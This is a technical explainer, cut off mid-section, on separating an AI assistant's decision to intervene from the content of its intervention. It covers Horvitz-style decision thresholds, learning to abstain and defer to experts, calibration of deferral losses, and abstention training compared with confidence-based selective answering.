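# Separating the decision to intervene from the content of the intervention in AI assistants

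## The two decisions and the threshold that connects them

An *intervention* is an optional act by an AI assistant, such as correcting a mistake, refusing a request, interrupting a conversation, calling a tool, asking a person for help, or answering a question it could have left unanswered. Each intervention involves two decisions: whether to act now, and what to do or say if the assistant acts. The *gate* is the part of the system that decides whether to intervene, and the *generator* is the part that produces the content. In a *joint design*, one model trained on one objective does both jobs. In a *split design*, the gate is a separate component or has its own training objective.

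Suppose an assistant monitors a budget while a user builds it in a spreadsheet. The cell for the yearly total adds up rows 2 to 13, but row 14 also contains a figure. The user may have missed it, or it may be a deposit they left out on purpose. The assistant has to decide whether to say anything and, if so, whether to point out the row, rewrite the formula or ask what the user meant. It can get one decision right and the other wrong. An accurate remark about row 14 annoys a user who excluded the row deliberately, and a well-timed warning does harm if the rewritten formula counts a subtotal twice. *When2Speak* (2026) points out that an agent in a group conversation may have a good answer and still do better to stay silent, because speaking would interrupt the flow or duplicate another participant's role.

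### Why a chat model runs the two together

An ordinary chat model has no separate step for deciding whether to intervene. Its developers train it on conversations divided into turns, with special markers that show whose turn it is and where the turn ends. *Gemma* (2024), a report on a family of open models from Google, describes a typical format in which a model turn follows each user turn. Training on such data adjusts the probability of each next piece of a reply, on the assumption that a reply is due. The model can learn to write "I don't know" or "I can't help with that", but these are also replies, and the model chooses them the same way it chooses any other. An empty turn is possible in principle, but few training examples contain one, so models are rarely trained to stay silent.

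*People Making Conversation* (Bastani and Modarressi, 2026) tested six voice systems at pauses in recorded conversations where the human listener had stayed silent and the speaker had gone on. The commercial systems stayed silent at 0 to 2% of these pauses. A detector requests a response from them once speech stops, so the detector is in effect a crude gate. Lengthening the silence that triggers GPT Realtime from 300 to 500 milliseconds reduced the share of pauses at which it spoke from 26% to 17%, with no change to the underlying model. Two models that listen and speak at the same time, PersonaPlex and Moshi, stayed silent at 22% and 39% of the pauses, because nothing forces them to respond. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) found that, outside speech too, language models intervene more often and earlier than people do.

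Developers can train a model to stay silent. *DiscussLLM* (Patel, Melvin and colleagues, 2025) taught a model to emit a special silent token whenever it had nothing worth adding to a group discussion. OpenAI taught ChatGPT to decide when to respond and when to stay quiet in group chats, which were a pilot feature. The company began winding down group chats in July 2026 to keep the product simpler, according to its *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*.

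### How sure is sure enough

The standard rule for when to act comes from *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the person or the program can start something. Horvitz's test system, LookOut, had a gate and a generator. The gate was a text classifier that read each email the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule an appointment. If the probability was high enough, the generator worked out the date, opened the calendar and filled in the form.

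The argument needs four outcomes: the user wants help or does not, and the system acts or does not. Write p for the probability that the user wants help, given the evidence, and u for the value of each outcome to the user. Then:

value of acting = p × u(act, wants help) + (1 − p) × u(act, does not)

value of silence = p × u(silent, wants help) + (1 − p) × u(silent, does not)

Let B be the benefit of acting when the user wants help, u(act, wants help) − u(silent, wants help). Let C be the cost of acting when the user does not, u(silent, does not) − u(act, does not). Subtracting the second line from the first leaves pB − (1 − p)C, and this is positive exactly when

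**p > C / (B + C)**

Medicine has the same rule. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates Pauker and Kassirer's result that a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Multiplying the numerator and denominator by H gives H/(H + B), which matches the earlier formula.

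Suppose that a correct warning about row 14 saves the user six minutes and a needless one wastes two. The threshold is 2/(6 + 2) = 0.25, so the assistant should speak even when it is probably wrong, provided its chance of being right is above 25%. If the user is with a client, and a needless interruption does as much damage as 14 lost minutes, the threshold rises to 0.7. If instead the budget is due in an hour and a correct warning is worth 18 minutes, the threshold drops to 0.1. Horvitz expected deep concentration on another task to raise the threshold and hurry to lower it, because a missed chance to help does more harm when the user is in a hurry. A Microsoft design guideline similarly advises designers to time interruptions by the user's current task and environment.

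Asking is a third option, and it replaces the single threshold with two. Suppose the question "Did you mean to leave out row 14?" saves four minutes if there is an error and wastes half a minute if there is none. The assistant should then stay silent when the probability of an error is below about 0.11, ask when it is between about 0.11 and 0.43, and give the correction without asking when it is higher.

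Scoring rules for question answering use the same arithmetic. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes one point for a correct answer, zero for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a mistake. With B = 1 and C = t/(1 − t), the threshold is t. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a different scale, on which a correct answer earns 1 − t and a mistake loses t, but the threshold is again t. It also cautions that the scores supply an incentive but do not ensure that the model has a correct value for p, which applies to every version of the rule.

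The rule also evaluates each intervention in isolation, although the value of one more suggestion depends on how many the user is already looking at. *Gumbo*, a desktop assistant described in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025), used Horvitz's framework to filter its suggestions, but too many still got through, so its developers added a cap of one a minute. An assistant that stays silent now can also still speak later, and Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) count that option as part of the value of silence in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of assistants that act unasked. If a short wait would bring better evidence, the threshold for acting immediately should be higher.

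### The content moves the threshold

The six-minute figure assumed a correct warning. Suppose that, when there is a real error, the generator proposes the right fix with probability q, and that a wrong fix causes the user four minutes of confusion. Then B = 6q − 4(1 − q). With C still at two minutes, a generator that is right 80% of the time gives B = 4 and a threshold of 0.33. At 60%, the threshold is 0.5. At 40%, B is zero, and the assistant should say nothing even if it is certain that the error exists.

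An engineer who swaps the generator therefore has to reset the gate, even if the two share no code. More generally, Tang and colleagues state that a fixed threshold on the probability of need is guaranteed to be the best policy only if the value of intervening rises with that probability and the other features of the action are either held fixed or correctly included in the calculation. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (Talukder and Haque, 2026) presents an assistant that offers short hints during a conversation, and describes a dependence that runs both ways. A good hint is wasted if the listener does not need it at that moment, and a real need does not justify interrupting when the system has nothing helpful to offer.

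This is the main objection in principle to a split design. It doesn't rule the design out, because a gate can allow for the generator's average quality. But a generator with an average of 80% may nearly always repair one kind of formula and nearly always break another, and a gate with no information about the draft will treat both kinds alike.

### One hundred cases

Suppose the spreadsheet assistant examines 100 suspicious cells. For each, the gate outputs a probability that the cell contains an error the user would want to hear about.

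| Stated probability | Cases | Real errors | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 10 | 6 | 0.60 |
| 0.40 | 10 | 4 | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 20 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 60 | 0 | 0.00 |

Only 12 of the 100 cells need a warning, which is a realistic share. In Talukder and Haque's test set of 28,058 pauses in conversation, about 12% needed a hint.

With the generator that is right 80% of the time, the threshold is 0.33 and the assistant speaks in the top two rows. Its *coverage*, the share of cases in which it acts, is 20%. Ten of its 20 warnings concern real errors, a *precision* of 50%, and they catch ten of the 12 real errors, a *recall* of 83%. *Risk* is the error rate among the cases in which the system acts. If the generator gets eight of the ten real errors right, 12 of the 20 interventions fail, ten because there was no error and two because the content was wrong, so the risk is 60%.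 Precision measures only the gate, while risk also counts bad content. A stricter threshold of 0.5 would cut coverage to 10% and raise precision to 60%, but recall would fall to 50%.

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of the gate. The gate is right in 88 of the 100 cases, but a gate that never opened would also be right in 88. Tang and colleagues warn of this problem wherever needs are rare. The gate saves the user a net 20 minutes, while one that never opened would save none. Eight good fixes save 48 minutes, two bad ones waste eight, and ten needless warnings waste 20.

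*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The lower three rows are well calibrated or nearly so, but the top row is overconfident, with a stated probability of 0.80 and an observed frequency of 0.60. *Discrimination* is how well the scores rank cases that need intervention above those that do not. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen real error has a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless cell, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Here it is 0.93, and relabelling the top row 0.60 would not change it, because the order would stay the same.

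Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) note in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of models that can decline to predict, that a threshold often needs only an accurate ranking. An engineer with labelled cases can adjust the threshold until the results look right. Calibration starts to matter when the threshold is calculated from C and B. When the user is back in front of the client, C is 14 minutes and B is four, so the threshold is 14/18, or 0.78. The stated probability of 0.80 is above the threshold, but the true probability of 0.60 is below it. The gate therefore opens all ten times and the user loses a net 32 minutes, even though the gate's AUROC is unchanged.

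### Where a gate can sit

The oldest position is *before the generator*, as in LookOut. The gate takes the situation as input, and nothing else runs unless it opens. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (2026) uses a small controller, which is not a language model, to decide when to call one. In *ProACT* (2026), a language model first diagnoses whether the current turn in a group chat requires intervention, then stays silent or writes a message. An early gate saves computation when most moments need no intervention, and engineers can add it to an existing generator. However, it can only estimate p and has to assume B. Hendrickx and colleagues also observe that it shares no information with the component it guards, so it often misses that component's particular mistakes.

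A gate *inside the generator* may be a token, like the silent token of Patel and colleagues, or a reading of the model's internal activity. Talukder and Haque attached a small classifier to a middle layer of a language model. If the classifier's score passes the threshold, the computation continues through the remaining layers and produces the hint. Otherwise, it stops there. Hendrickx and colleagues expect such integration to help performance because the two functions can adapt to each other during training, but they add that the effects of the two can then no longer be separated inside the model. A gate inside a network can still be trained with its own objective.

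*After the draft*, the gate can judge the actual content. It may apply a threshold to the system's confidence in its answer, or it may be a *critic*, a model that evaluates another model's work. Only a gate in this position can estimate B for the case at hand as well as p. But the system must produce a draft every time, including for the 80 spreadsheet cells that the user will hear nothing about.

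Finally, a gate can sit *around a whole agent*, a system that works through a long task with tools. The gate may halt the run, pass it to a person or hold back one action until someone approves it. The threshold formula applies less well here. Tang and colleagues treat permission as a hard limit, so the agent may not make an unauthorised payment, however large the expected benefit. Interruptions also do more damage, because they can ruin a run that would have succeeded. The survey cites work on an "intervention paradox", in which a gate predicted failures with a high AUROC but the agent completed fewer tasks once the gate could intervene.

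### What a split might improve

One hope is that a separate gate will be better *calibrated*, meaning that it intervenes at the right rate and changes that rate when the consequences of mistakes change. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) gives a reason to test this. Moon found that small open models barely responded when the prompt raised the confidence they needed before answering, whereas raising a threshold applied outside the model cannot increase the share of questions answered.

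*Oversight* depends on whether a person can inspect, adjust and overrule the decision to act without retraining the part that writes the content. LookOut let users set the thresholds themselves, or state their utilities and have the system compute the thresholds. Participants interviewed for *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026) also wanted a say in what an assistant could observe and when it could step in, and one said that the wish for help comes and goes within a single session. A separate gate is an obvious place to let users control when the assistant steps in, although adjusting it does not improve the quality of the interventions it allows.

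The same participants wanted *interpretability*: they wanted to understand what the assistant had attended to and why it had intervened. Hendrickx and colleagues list transparency among the benefits of a separate gate, arguing that it makes clear why a prediction did or did not appear. That seems too generous. A separate gate shows which component blocked the message, but a bare score of 0.40 from a neural network explains the decision no better than a silent token from a joint model. A harder test is whether the gate's signal tracks something identifiable, such as a likely error or a missing permission, and whether the explanation shown to the user cites the evidence that opened the gate. Tang and colleagues ask for records of that evidence, because a system can generate a plausible explanation afterwards that is unrelated to the decision.

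## What theory says about training the gate separately

Most of the theory concerns classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list. A classifier that can decline to answer has the same two parts as an assistant. The part that chooses the label corresponds to the generator, and theorists call the gate a *rejector*. When the gate stays closed, the system either *abstains*, so nobody answers, or *defers*, so a person or another model answers instead. Theorists disagree about when the gate needs to be a separate function, and about whether engineers should train it alongside the classifier or afterwards.

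### Chow's rule

Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, traces the field to C. K. Chow, who analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1957 and 1970. Suppose that a wrong label costs 1, a right one costs nothing and abstaining costs c. If the most likely label has probability p, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p. The system should therefore answer when

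**p ≥ 1 − c**

This is the threshold from the previous section, with B = c and C = 1 − c. If the penalty for abstaining is a fifth of the penalty for a mistake, the system should answer when it is at least 80% sure.

If the classifier's probabilities are correct, no other policy does better, and the gate is a comparison with one number. When mistakes become more serious relative to silence, c falls and an engineer only has to change that number. With a learned gate, a new value of c usually means retraining, as Hendrickx and colleagues point out. The case for a separate gate therefore depends on the classifier's probabilities being wrong.

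### Confidence in the wrong places

A classifier with limited flexibility can be most confident where it fails. Suppose the inputs are points spread evenly along a line from 0 to 10. Every point above 5 is a plus and every point between 3 and 5 is a minus, but below 3 the labels are coin flips. The classifier can cut the line only once. Its best cut is at 5, with minus below and plus above. It gets half of the points below 3 wrong, or 15% of all points.

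The usual measure of confidence for such a classifier is the distance from the cut. By that measure, confidence is lowest near 5, where the classifier is always right, and very high near 0, where it does no better than chance. A confidence threshold rejects a band centred on 5, so it can't reject the whole noisy stretch without rejecting every case. If abstaining adds a loss of 0.2, the best threshold rejects nothing and gives an average loss of 0.15 per case. A separate gate that rejects everything below 3 gives an average loss of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

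Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, in *Learning with Rejection* (2016), used a similar picture to argue that the gate should be a function in its own right. Let h(x) be the classifier's label for input x, y the true label, and r(x) the gate's score, which is positive when the gate is open. Their loss for a single case is

**1[h(x) ≠ y] · 1[r(x) > 0] + c · 1[r(x) ≤ 0]**

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The first term adds 1 for a wrong label that the gate lets through. The second adds c whenever the gate is closed, whatever the classifier would have answered. A wrong label behind a closed gate costs nothing extra, so a classifier trained on this loss can neglect the cases that the gate will reject.

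An engineer could make the confidence score in the example usable by learning from labelled cases how often the classifier errs at each position to the left or right of the cut. This would effectively be a separately trained gate, and it would work only because each score corresponds to a single point. With richer inputs, easy and hard cases can have the same score.

Cortes and colleagues compared their method with the leading confidence-based algorithm on seven small public data sets. With c at 0.25, the separate gate had a lower average loss on six of them, and the difference was statistically significant on five. On one, the loss fell from 0.158 to 0.043. The advantage did not come only from rejecting more cases. On a diabetes data set, they adjusted the older algorithm's threshold until it rejected the same share of cases, and it still got 11.2% of the remaining cases wrong, compared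 with 4.3% for the separate gate. On the seventh data set, however, the separate gate rejected 98% of cases and did slightly worse than the older algorithm, which suggests that a gate trained at a fixed c may end up almost never answering.

In this design the gate is a separate function, but both functions still train together on one loss. A simpler alternative is to make "abstain" one more label, chosen whenever its score is highest, much as a language model can output a silent token. *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) constructs a case where this alternative fails. The inputs fill a disc. One straight line separates predictable points from points with random labels, and another separates the two labels among the predictable points. A linear classifier and a linear gate solve this perfectly. With three linear scores, "abstain" is chosen only where its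 score exceeds the other two. That region is generally a wedge, but the region to reject is everything on one side of a line. More complex scores would fix this, so the example matters most for small models.

### When someone else will answer

Abstention can carry a fixed penalty, but the penalty for deferral depends on who receives the case. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) describe a hypothetical model that is unreliable on non-pigmented melanoma and passes such cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should answer itself. Madras and colleagues therefore replaced the constant c with the expert's own loss on each case, and proved that abstention is the special case in which that loss is always the same.

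Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, wrote the loss as a count of the whole system's errors, with m for the expert's answer:

**1[h(x) ≠ y] · 1[the system answers] + 1[m ≠ y] · 1[the system defers]**

The best policy is to defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's most likely label. A classifier that is 70% sure should answer if the expert has a 60% chance of being right, and defer if that chance is 90%. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) points out that this generalises Chow's rule, which uses a fixed cost in place of an expert of known accuracy.

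The gate now needs a second estimate, which is often harder to make than the first. For example, a radiologist may have a patient's records as well as the X-ray. The gate has to predict from the X-ray alone whether the radiologist will get the diagnosis right, and it can only learn to do this from examples of the radiologist's decisions.

### The best classifier may be the wrong partner

Suppose a bookkeeper handles the cases that a spreadsheet assistant defers. Of 100 suspicious cells, 60 contain formulas and 40 contain imported figures. The assistant's model is so small that it can learn only one of two rules for telling real errors from harmless cells.

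| | Formulas judged correctly (of 60) | Imported figures judged correctly (of 40) | Total alone | Total with the bookkeeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper | 57 | 20 | 77 | – |
| Rule A | 54 | 20 | 74 | 77 |
| Rule B | 30 | 36 | 66 | 93 |

An engineer who trains the model first will choose rule A. The best gate then sends the formulas to the bookkeeper, and either can take the imported figures with the same result. Together they get 77 right, no more than the bookkeeper alone. Joint training can find rule B, which is worse on its own but good where the bookkeeper is weak. A larger model that could learn both rules would get 90 right alone and 93 with the bookkeeper, and the order of training would no longer matter.

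Mozannar and Sontag give a geometric example. Suppose a classifier can separate labels only with a straight line. The data come from two groups of, say, patients, and the expert is always right about the larger group. A classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups and is likely to separate the labels in neither. The best classifier to pair with the expert fits only the smaller group.

### How much training in stages can lose

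Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, measured how bad this problem can get. In staged training, the classifier first minimises its own average error, and the gate then minimises the system's error with the classifier fixed. Joint training chooses both together to minimise the system's error.

Their bound depends on the *VC dimension* of each class of models, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of three. Write D for the VC dimension of the classifier's class and G for that of the gate's class. Charusaie and colleagues proved that the worst-case gap in error between staged and joint training satisfies

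**1/(D + 1) ≤ gap ≤ G/D**

If D is 9, then for some combination of data and expert, staged training causes at least ten extra errors per hundred cases. If D is 1,000 and G is 10, it causes at most one extra error per hundred. This favours adding a small gate to a large, capable model, since training such a model without regard to the expert adds few errors.

The theorem covers two-label problems and assumes that each training stage finds the true optimum on unlimited data. The lower bound holds for every choice of model classes, but the upper bound holds only for the most favourable pair of classes with the given dimensions. An engineer therefore can't use G/D as a guarantee for a particular network.

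### When the two routes meet

Mao, Mohri and Zhong came to a more encouraging conclusion about abstention at a fixed cost. Their first stage trains the classifier in the ordinary way. The second keeps the classifier fixed and trains the gate on

**1[h(x) ≠ y] · Φ(−r(x)) + c · Φ(r(x))**

where Φ is a smooth decreasing function, such as Φ(t) = exp(−t). Each mistake by the classifier pushes the gate's score down, while every case, right or wrong, pushes it up with weight c. Suppose that the classifier errs with probability e on inputs like x. With the exponential function, the best score is ½ ln(c/e), which is positive exactly when e is below c. If c is 0.2, a classifier that is wrong half the time gets a score of −0.46 and the gate closes. One that is wrong 5% of the time gets +0.69 and the gate opens.

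The second stage recovers Chow's rule from the classifier's mistakes, without relying on its confidence scores. On the line from 0 to 10, it would learn to reject the points below 3.

Mao and colleagues then bounded the whole system's excess loss by the sum of two terms, one for each stage. If the classifier and the gate can take any form, both terms vanish as training approaches perfection, and staged training reaches the same optimum as joint training. With restricted models, terms called *minimisability gaps* remain in the bound, so it no longer guarantees the best available classifier and gate.

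This is consistent with the result of Charusaie and colleagues, where the losses arise because the classifier is restricted. An unrestricted classifier can be as good as possible on every input at once, without doing worse on some cases to do better on others, so the classifier that is best alone is also best in the combined system. Mozannar and Sontag's formula for the optimum implies the same.

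Limits in the existing proofs weaken one common argument for joint training. The loss in the previous part counts errors, so it changes in jumps and is hard to minimise directly. Researchers substitute a smooth *surrogate loss* and try to prove it *consistent*, meaning that its minimum coincides with the minimum of the original. Mozannar and Sontag proved this for their joint surrogate, but only for unrestricted models, where staged training can also reach the optimum. Their argument that joint training is necessary relied on restricted models. Mao reports that Mozannar and other colleagues showed in 2023 that the surrogate can miss a perfect classifier and gate even when the restricted classes contain them.

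Staged losses can have the missing property, which theorists call *realizable consistency*. Mao and colleagues proved this for their two-stage losses, but when abstaining has a fixed positive cost, the proof covers only problems that the classifier can solve without errors or rejections. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) extends the theory to deferral and proves that, for a gate that chooses between two experts, a staged loss can have both realizable consistency and the guarantee for unrestricted models. But the experts are fixed before this gate is trained, so the result can't turn rule A into rule B.

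### Optimisation and data

Joint training may not reach its optimum, even where that optimum is better. Mao and colleagues found that many natural joint losses for separate classifiers and gates lack the guarantee they wanted once there are more than two labels. They proved the guarantee for three joint losses, but each has a practical drawback. One is hard to optimise, another does not fit the usual output layer of a neural network, and the third is not convex, so training can stop at a poor solution. Staged training can use cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, and then leaves a smooth, simple optimisation problem for the gate. On three image benchmarks, the staged method consistently beat the leading methods that treat abstention as an extra label, while the joint method roughly matched them.

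*Regression*, the prediction of a number, has a related difficulty. *When No-Rejection Learning is Consistent for Regression with Rejection* (2023) warns that joint training may fit the wrong subset of the data or stop at a solution far worse than the best one. One plausible reason is that once the gate rejects a case, improving the prediction for it no longer lowers the loss, so an early rejection can become permanent. The paper examines when training the predictor on all the data, ignoring rejection, avoids this problem and still leads to the optimum.

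Joint training also needs the expert's answer for every training case. A hospital might have 100,000 X-rays with confirmed diagnoses but a particular radiologist's reading of only 1,000. Staged training can fit the classifier to the large set and use the small one only for the gate. Charusaie and colleagues proved a better error bound for this approach when the model class contains the best possible classifier. For typical model classes, the bound's term for learning the classifier shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so training on 100,000 cases instead of 1,000 would make it about ten times smaller. The terms for learning the gate still depend on the radiologist's 1,000 readings, and reaching a given accuracy still takes the same order of magnitude of readings.

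Training data for the second stage is harder to label when the system writes text. The gate's loss includes a term for whether the output was wrong. A computer can check this automatically when the output comes from a fixed list of labels, but a sentence may have many acceptable versions. *Learning to Reject with a Fixed Predictor* (2023) notes that people may have to judge each output by hand, and that these judgements apply only to the model that produced the outputs. Replacing the generator can therefore mean collecting the gate's training data again, as well as resetting its threshold.

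### Estimating whether the expert is right

A system can defer in the right cases and still give a badly wrong estimate of the expert's reliability. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, found this problem in Mozannar and Sontag's joint surrogate. The surrogate treats deferral as an extra label and uses a *softmax*, a function that turns scores into positive shares adding up to 1. Let s(y) be the share of the true label and s(defer) the share of deferral. The loss is

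**−log s(y) − 1[m = y] · log s(defer)**

The first term rewards the true label on every case, and the second rewards deferral only when the expert is right, which happens with probability a. Because the shares must add up to 1, the ideal share for deferral is a/(1 + a), and an engineer can recover a by calculating s(defer)/(1 − s(defer)). The ideal share is therefore at most 0.5, even for a perfect expert. If training pushes the share to 0.6, the formula estimates the expert's chance of being right at 150%, which is impossible.

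Verma and Nalisnick tested the loss on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten categories. Their simulated expert was right 75% of the time on five categories and guessed on the others. The estimate of the expert's accuracy exceeded 100% for 39.4% of test images. After they capped these values at 100%, the average gap between estimated and actual accuracy (the expected calibration error) was 7.58 percentage points. Their alternative trains a separate yes-or-no output for each label and for the expert, which reduced the calibration error to 3.01 points without lowering accuracy.

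The bad estimates don't necessarily change which cases the system defers, because that decision depends only on the highest score. They matter when the system shows a doctor the estimated risk, or when someone uses the estimate to decide whether a consultation is worthwhile. Capping the estimates at 100% doesn't help much, because an impossible 150% chance that the expert is right then becomes a certainty.

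Cao and colleagues traced the fault to treating deferral and the labels symmetrically, not to joint training in general. They proved that any surrogate in this family that does so has an unbounded estimate, with or without a softmax. The quantities are not symmetrical, because the label probabilities must add up to 1, while the expert's accuracy can be anything from 0 to 1.

Their repair applies an ordinary softmax to the labels alone. To estimate the expert's accuracy, it divides the exponential of the deferral score by the sum of all the exponentials except the largest one among the labels. If the exponentials are 3 and 1 for two labels and 9 for deferral, the old formula gives an accuracy of 9/4, or 225%, and the new one gives 9/(9 + 1), or 90%. The system still defers exactly when the deferral score is highest, and the new loss is also consistent for unrestricted models.

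Cao and colleagues tested the repair on CIFAR-100, using an expert who was right 75% of the time on 60 of the 100 categories. The calibration error fell from 18.7 to 5.6 points, slightly below the 6.1 of Verma and Nalisnick's method. Coverage rose from 60% to 93% and the system's error fell from 24.1% to 22.5%, so the system trained with the original loss had been deferring many cases needlessly. On a set of images labelled by real people, the calibration error fell from 22.9 to 8.1 points. All of these methods train the classifier and the gate together, which suggests that calibration depends at least as much on the form of the loss as on whether training is joint.

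### More than one expert

*Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) extended both the softmax loss and the yes-or-no alternative to systems that also choose which expert to ask. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, argue that making labels and experts compete in one set of scores creates new problems as the number of experts grows. With the original softmax loss, a case on which six of eight experts are right has seven times the weight of an ordinary training case. Cases on which many experts agree tend to be easy, so training concentrates on cases where it matters least who answers.

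One fix credits only the highest-scoring expert among those who were right. This removes the extra weight but lowers the others' scores, so the system may stop using a specialist who is valuable in a few rare cases. The asymmetric softmax has the correct target, but the labels and experts still affect each other's training, and this interference can grow with the number of experts.

Montreuil and colleagues separate the two completely. A softmax estimates the label probabilities, and an independent output for each expert estimates the probability that the expert is right. The gate compares these estimates. The team proved a bound on the system's excess error that does not worsen as experts are added, provided that each expert's weight in the loss stays fixed. In their experiments, this was the only method that remained stable with more experts, preserved rare specialists and improved on the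 classifier alone on every real data set.

The separation has a drawback that their guarantee does not capture. The label output is trained to give the correct probabilities on every input, whether or not an expert could take the case, so nothing in its loss would lead the small spreadsheet model to choose rule B over rule A. The design suits a classifier with enough capacity to do well on all inputs, but a small model with a strong partner may still do better if its training accounts for that partner's weaknesses.

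## Withholding answers: trained abstention or a separate confidence check

Two methods can keep a language model from giving an answer that is probably wrong. In *abstention training*, the model learns when to write "I don't know" instead of an answer, so the same model decides both whether to answer and what to say. In *selective answering*, the model answers every question, and a separate score then determines whether the user sees the answer. Both methods are meant to reduce false statements, unlike refusals on safety grounds, where the model may have a correct answer that it should not give.

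### Training a model to say "I don't know"

The simplest kind of abstention training changes the labels in the training data according to which questions the model answered correctly. The main version of *R-Tuning* (2023) keeps the correct answer in every label and adds a statement that the model is sure if it answered correctly, or unsure if it didn't. An "unsure" counts as an abstention. Another version replaces the label with a refusal, such as "I do not know the answer", for each question the model got wrong.

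Such labels describe one model at one time, and training on them can make a model abstain on other kinds of questions that it could have answered. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, tested a similar method that changed a label only if none of 256 sampled answers was correct. After training on CRAG, a set of factual questions, the model abstained on 91% of the school maths problems in another benchmark, although the original model had solved 83% of the problems.

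TruthRL uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out responses and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. A correct answer scores +1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −1, so the model maximizes its expected score by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 50%.

The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several responses to the same question and gives each an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. In a group with one abstention (reward 0) and one wrong answer (reward −1), the advantages are +1 and −1, so the model becomes more likely to abstain. If abstentions also earned −1, both advantages would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group. In a group with two correct answers and one abstention, the abstention's reward is below the mean, so the model becomes more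 likely to answer.

With Llama 3.1 8B and retrieved documents, TruthRL cut the share of CRAG questions answered wrongly from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised the share answered correctly from 48.8% to 56.6%. The model had learned to answer better as well as to abstain, and these totals don't show how much each change contributed to the drop in wrong answers.

### Scoring a finished answer

*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests four scores that an engineer can apply a threshold to.

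The confidence score that takes the least computation is the *log-probability* of the answer, averaged over its tokens (the word pieces that the model writes one at a time). If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the average is −0.51, which is equivalent to a probability of 0.6 per token. This score measures how predictable the wording is, so a model that splits its probability between "New York" and "New York City" can get a low score even if both are right.

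*P(True)* comes from a second prompt, which shows the model its own answer and asks whether that answer is true. The score is the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False".

*Semantic entropy* measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. Zhang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. If p is the share of answers in a group, the entropy is the sum of −p × log p over all groups. Ten answers that agree give 0, a split of eight and two gives 0.50, and five groups of two give 1.61. A low value means high confidence. The score requires ten extra generations per question, and it misses any mistake the model makes every time.

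A *correctness probe* is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity at the end of its answer. Zhang and colleagues trained one on answers that a judge had marked right or wrong. The probe adds almost no computation when the system is running, but training it requires those marked answers.

### Why coverage has to match

Zhang and colleagues compare two hypothetical models. The first answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the second answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Per hundred questions, the first gives about five correct answers and 0.05 false ones, and the second gives 72 correct answers and eight false ones. These counts don't show which model is better at choosing what to withhold. Even withholding answers at random reduces the number of false statements, and the second model might also be right 99% of the time if it answered only the 5% of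 questions it was most confident about.

A fair comparison therefore holds coverage, the share of questions answered, fixed. Selective answering can be set to any coverage, so it can match the one natural coverage of an abstention-trained model. If TruthRL answers 73% of the questions, selective answering should keep the 73% of its answers with the highest confidence scores. The two sets of answers can then be compared by their number of errors.

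### Better answers or better withholding

At equal coverage, one method can have a lower risk than another for only two reasons: it gets more questions right, or more of the answers it withholds would have been wrong. Zhang and colleagues separated these by comparing each method with the model before any training:

errors left = wrong at first − (fixed − broken) − wrong answers withheld

"Fixed" counts wrong answers that become right, and "broken" counts right answers that become wrong. Let c be the coverage and r₀ the error rate of the starting model when it answers everything. Dividing by the number of questions answered gives

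**risk = r₀/c − A − D × (1 − c)/c**

A is *answering ability*, the net number of answers fixed as a share of the questions answered. D is *distinguishing ability*, the share of withheld questions that the starting model would have got wrong. The rest of the formula is the same for every method at a given coverage.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 wrong. A gate withholds 30 answers, of which 24 were wrong, so D is 80%. That leaves 16 errors in 70 answers, a risk of 23%. The formula gives the same result: 0.4/0.7 − 0.8 × 0.3/0.7 = 0.23. Now suppose that training also corrects seven of the remaining wrong answers and makes two right ones wrong. That leaves 11 errors, and the risk falls to 16%. A gate that withheld 30 answers and left the rest unchanged would match this only if 29 of the 30 were wrong.

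The split is exact, but it measures D against the starting model's mistakes, so it credits a trained model for declining to answer a question that it has since learned to answer.

### The comparison

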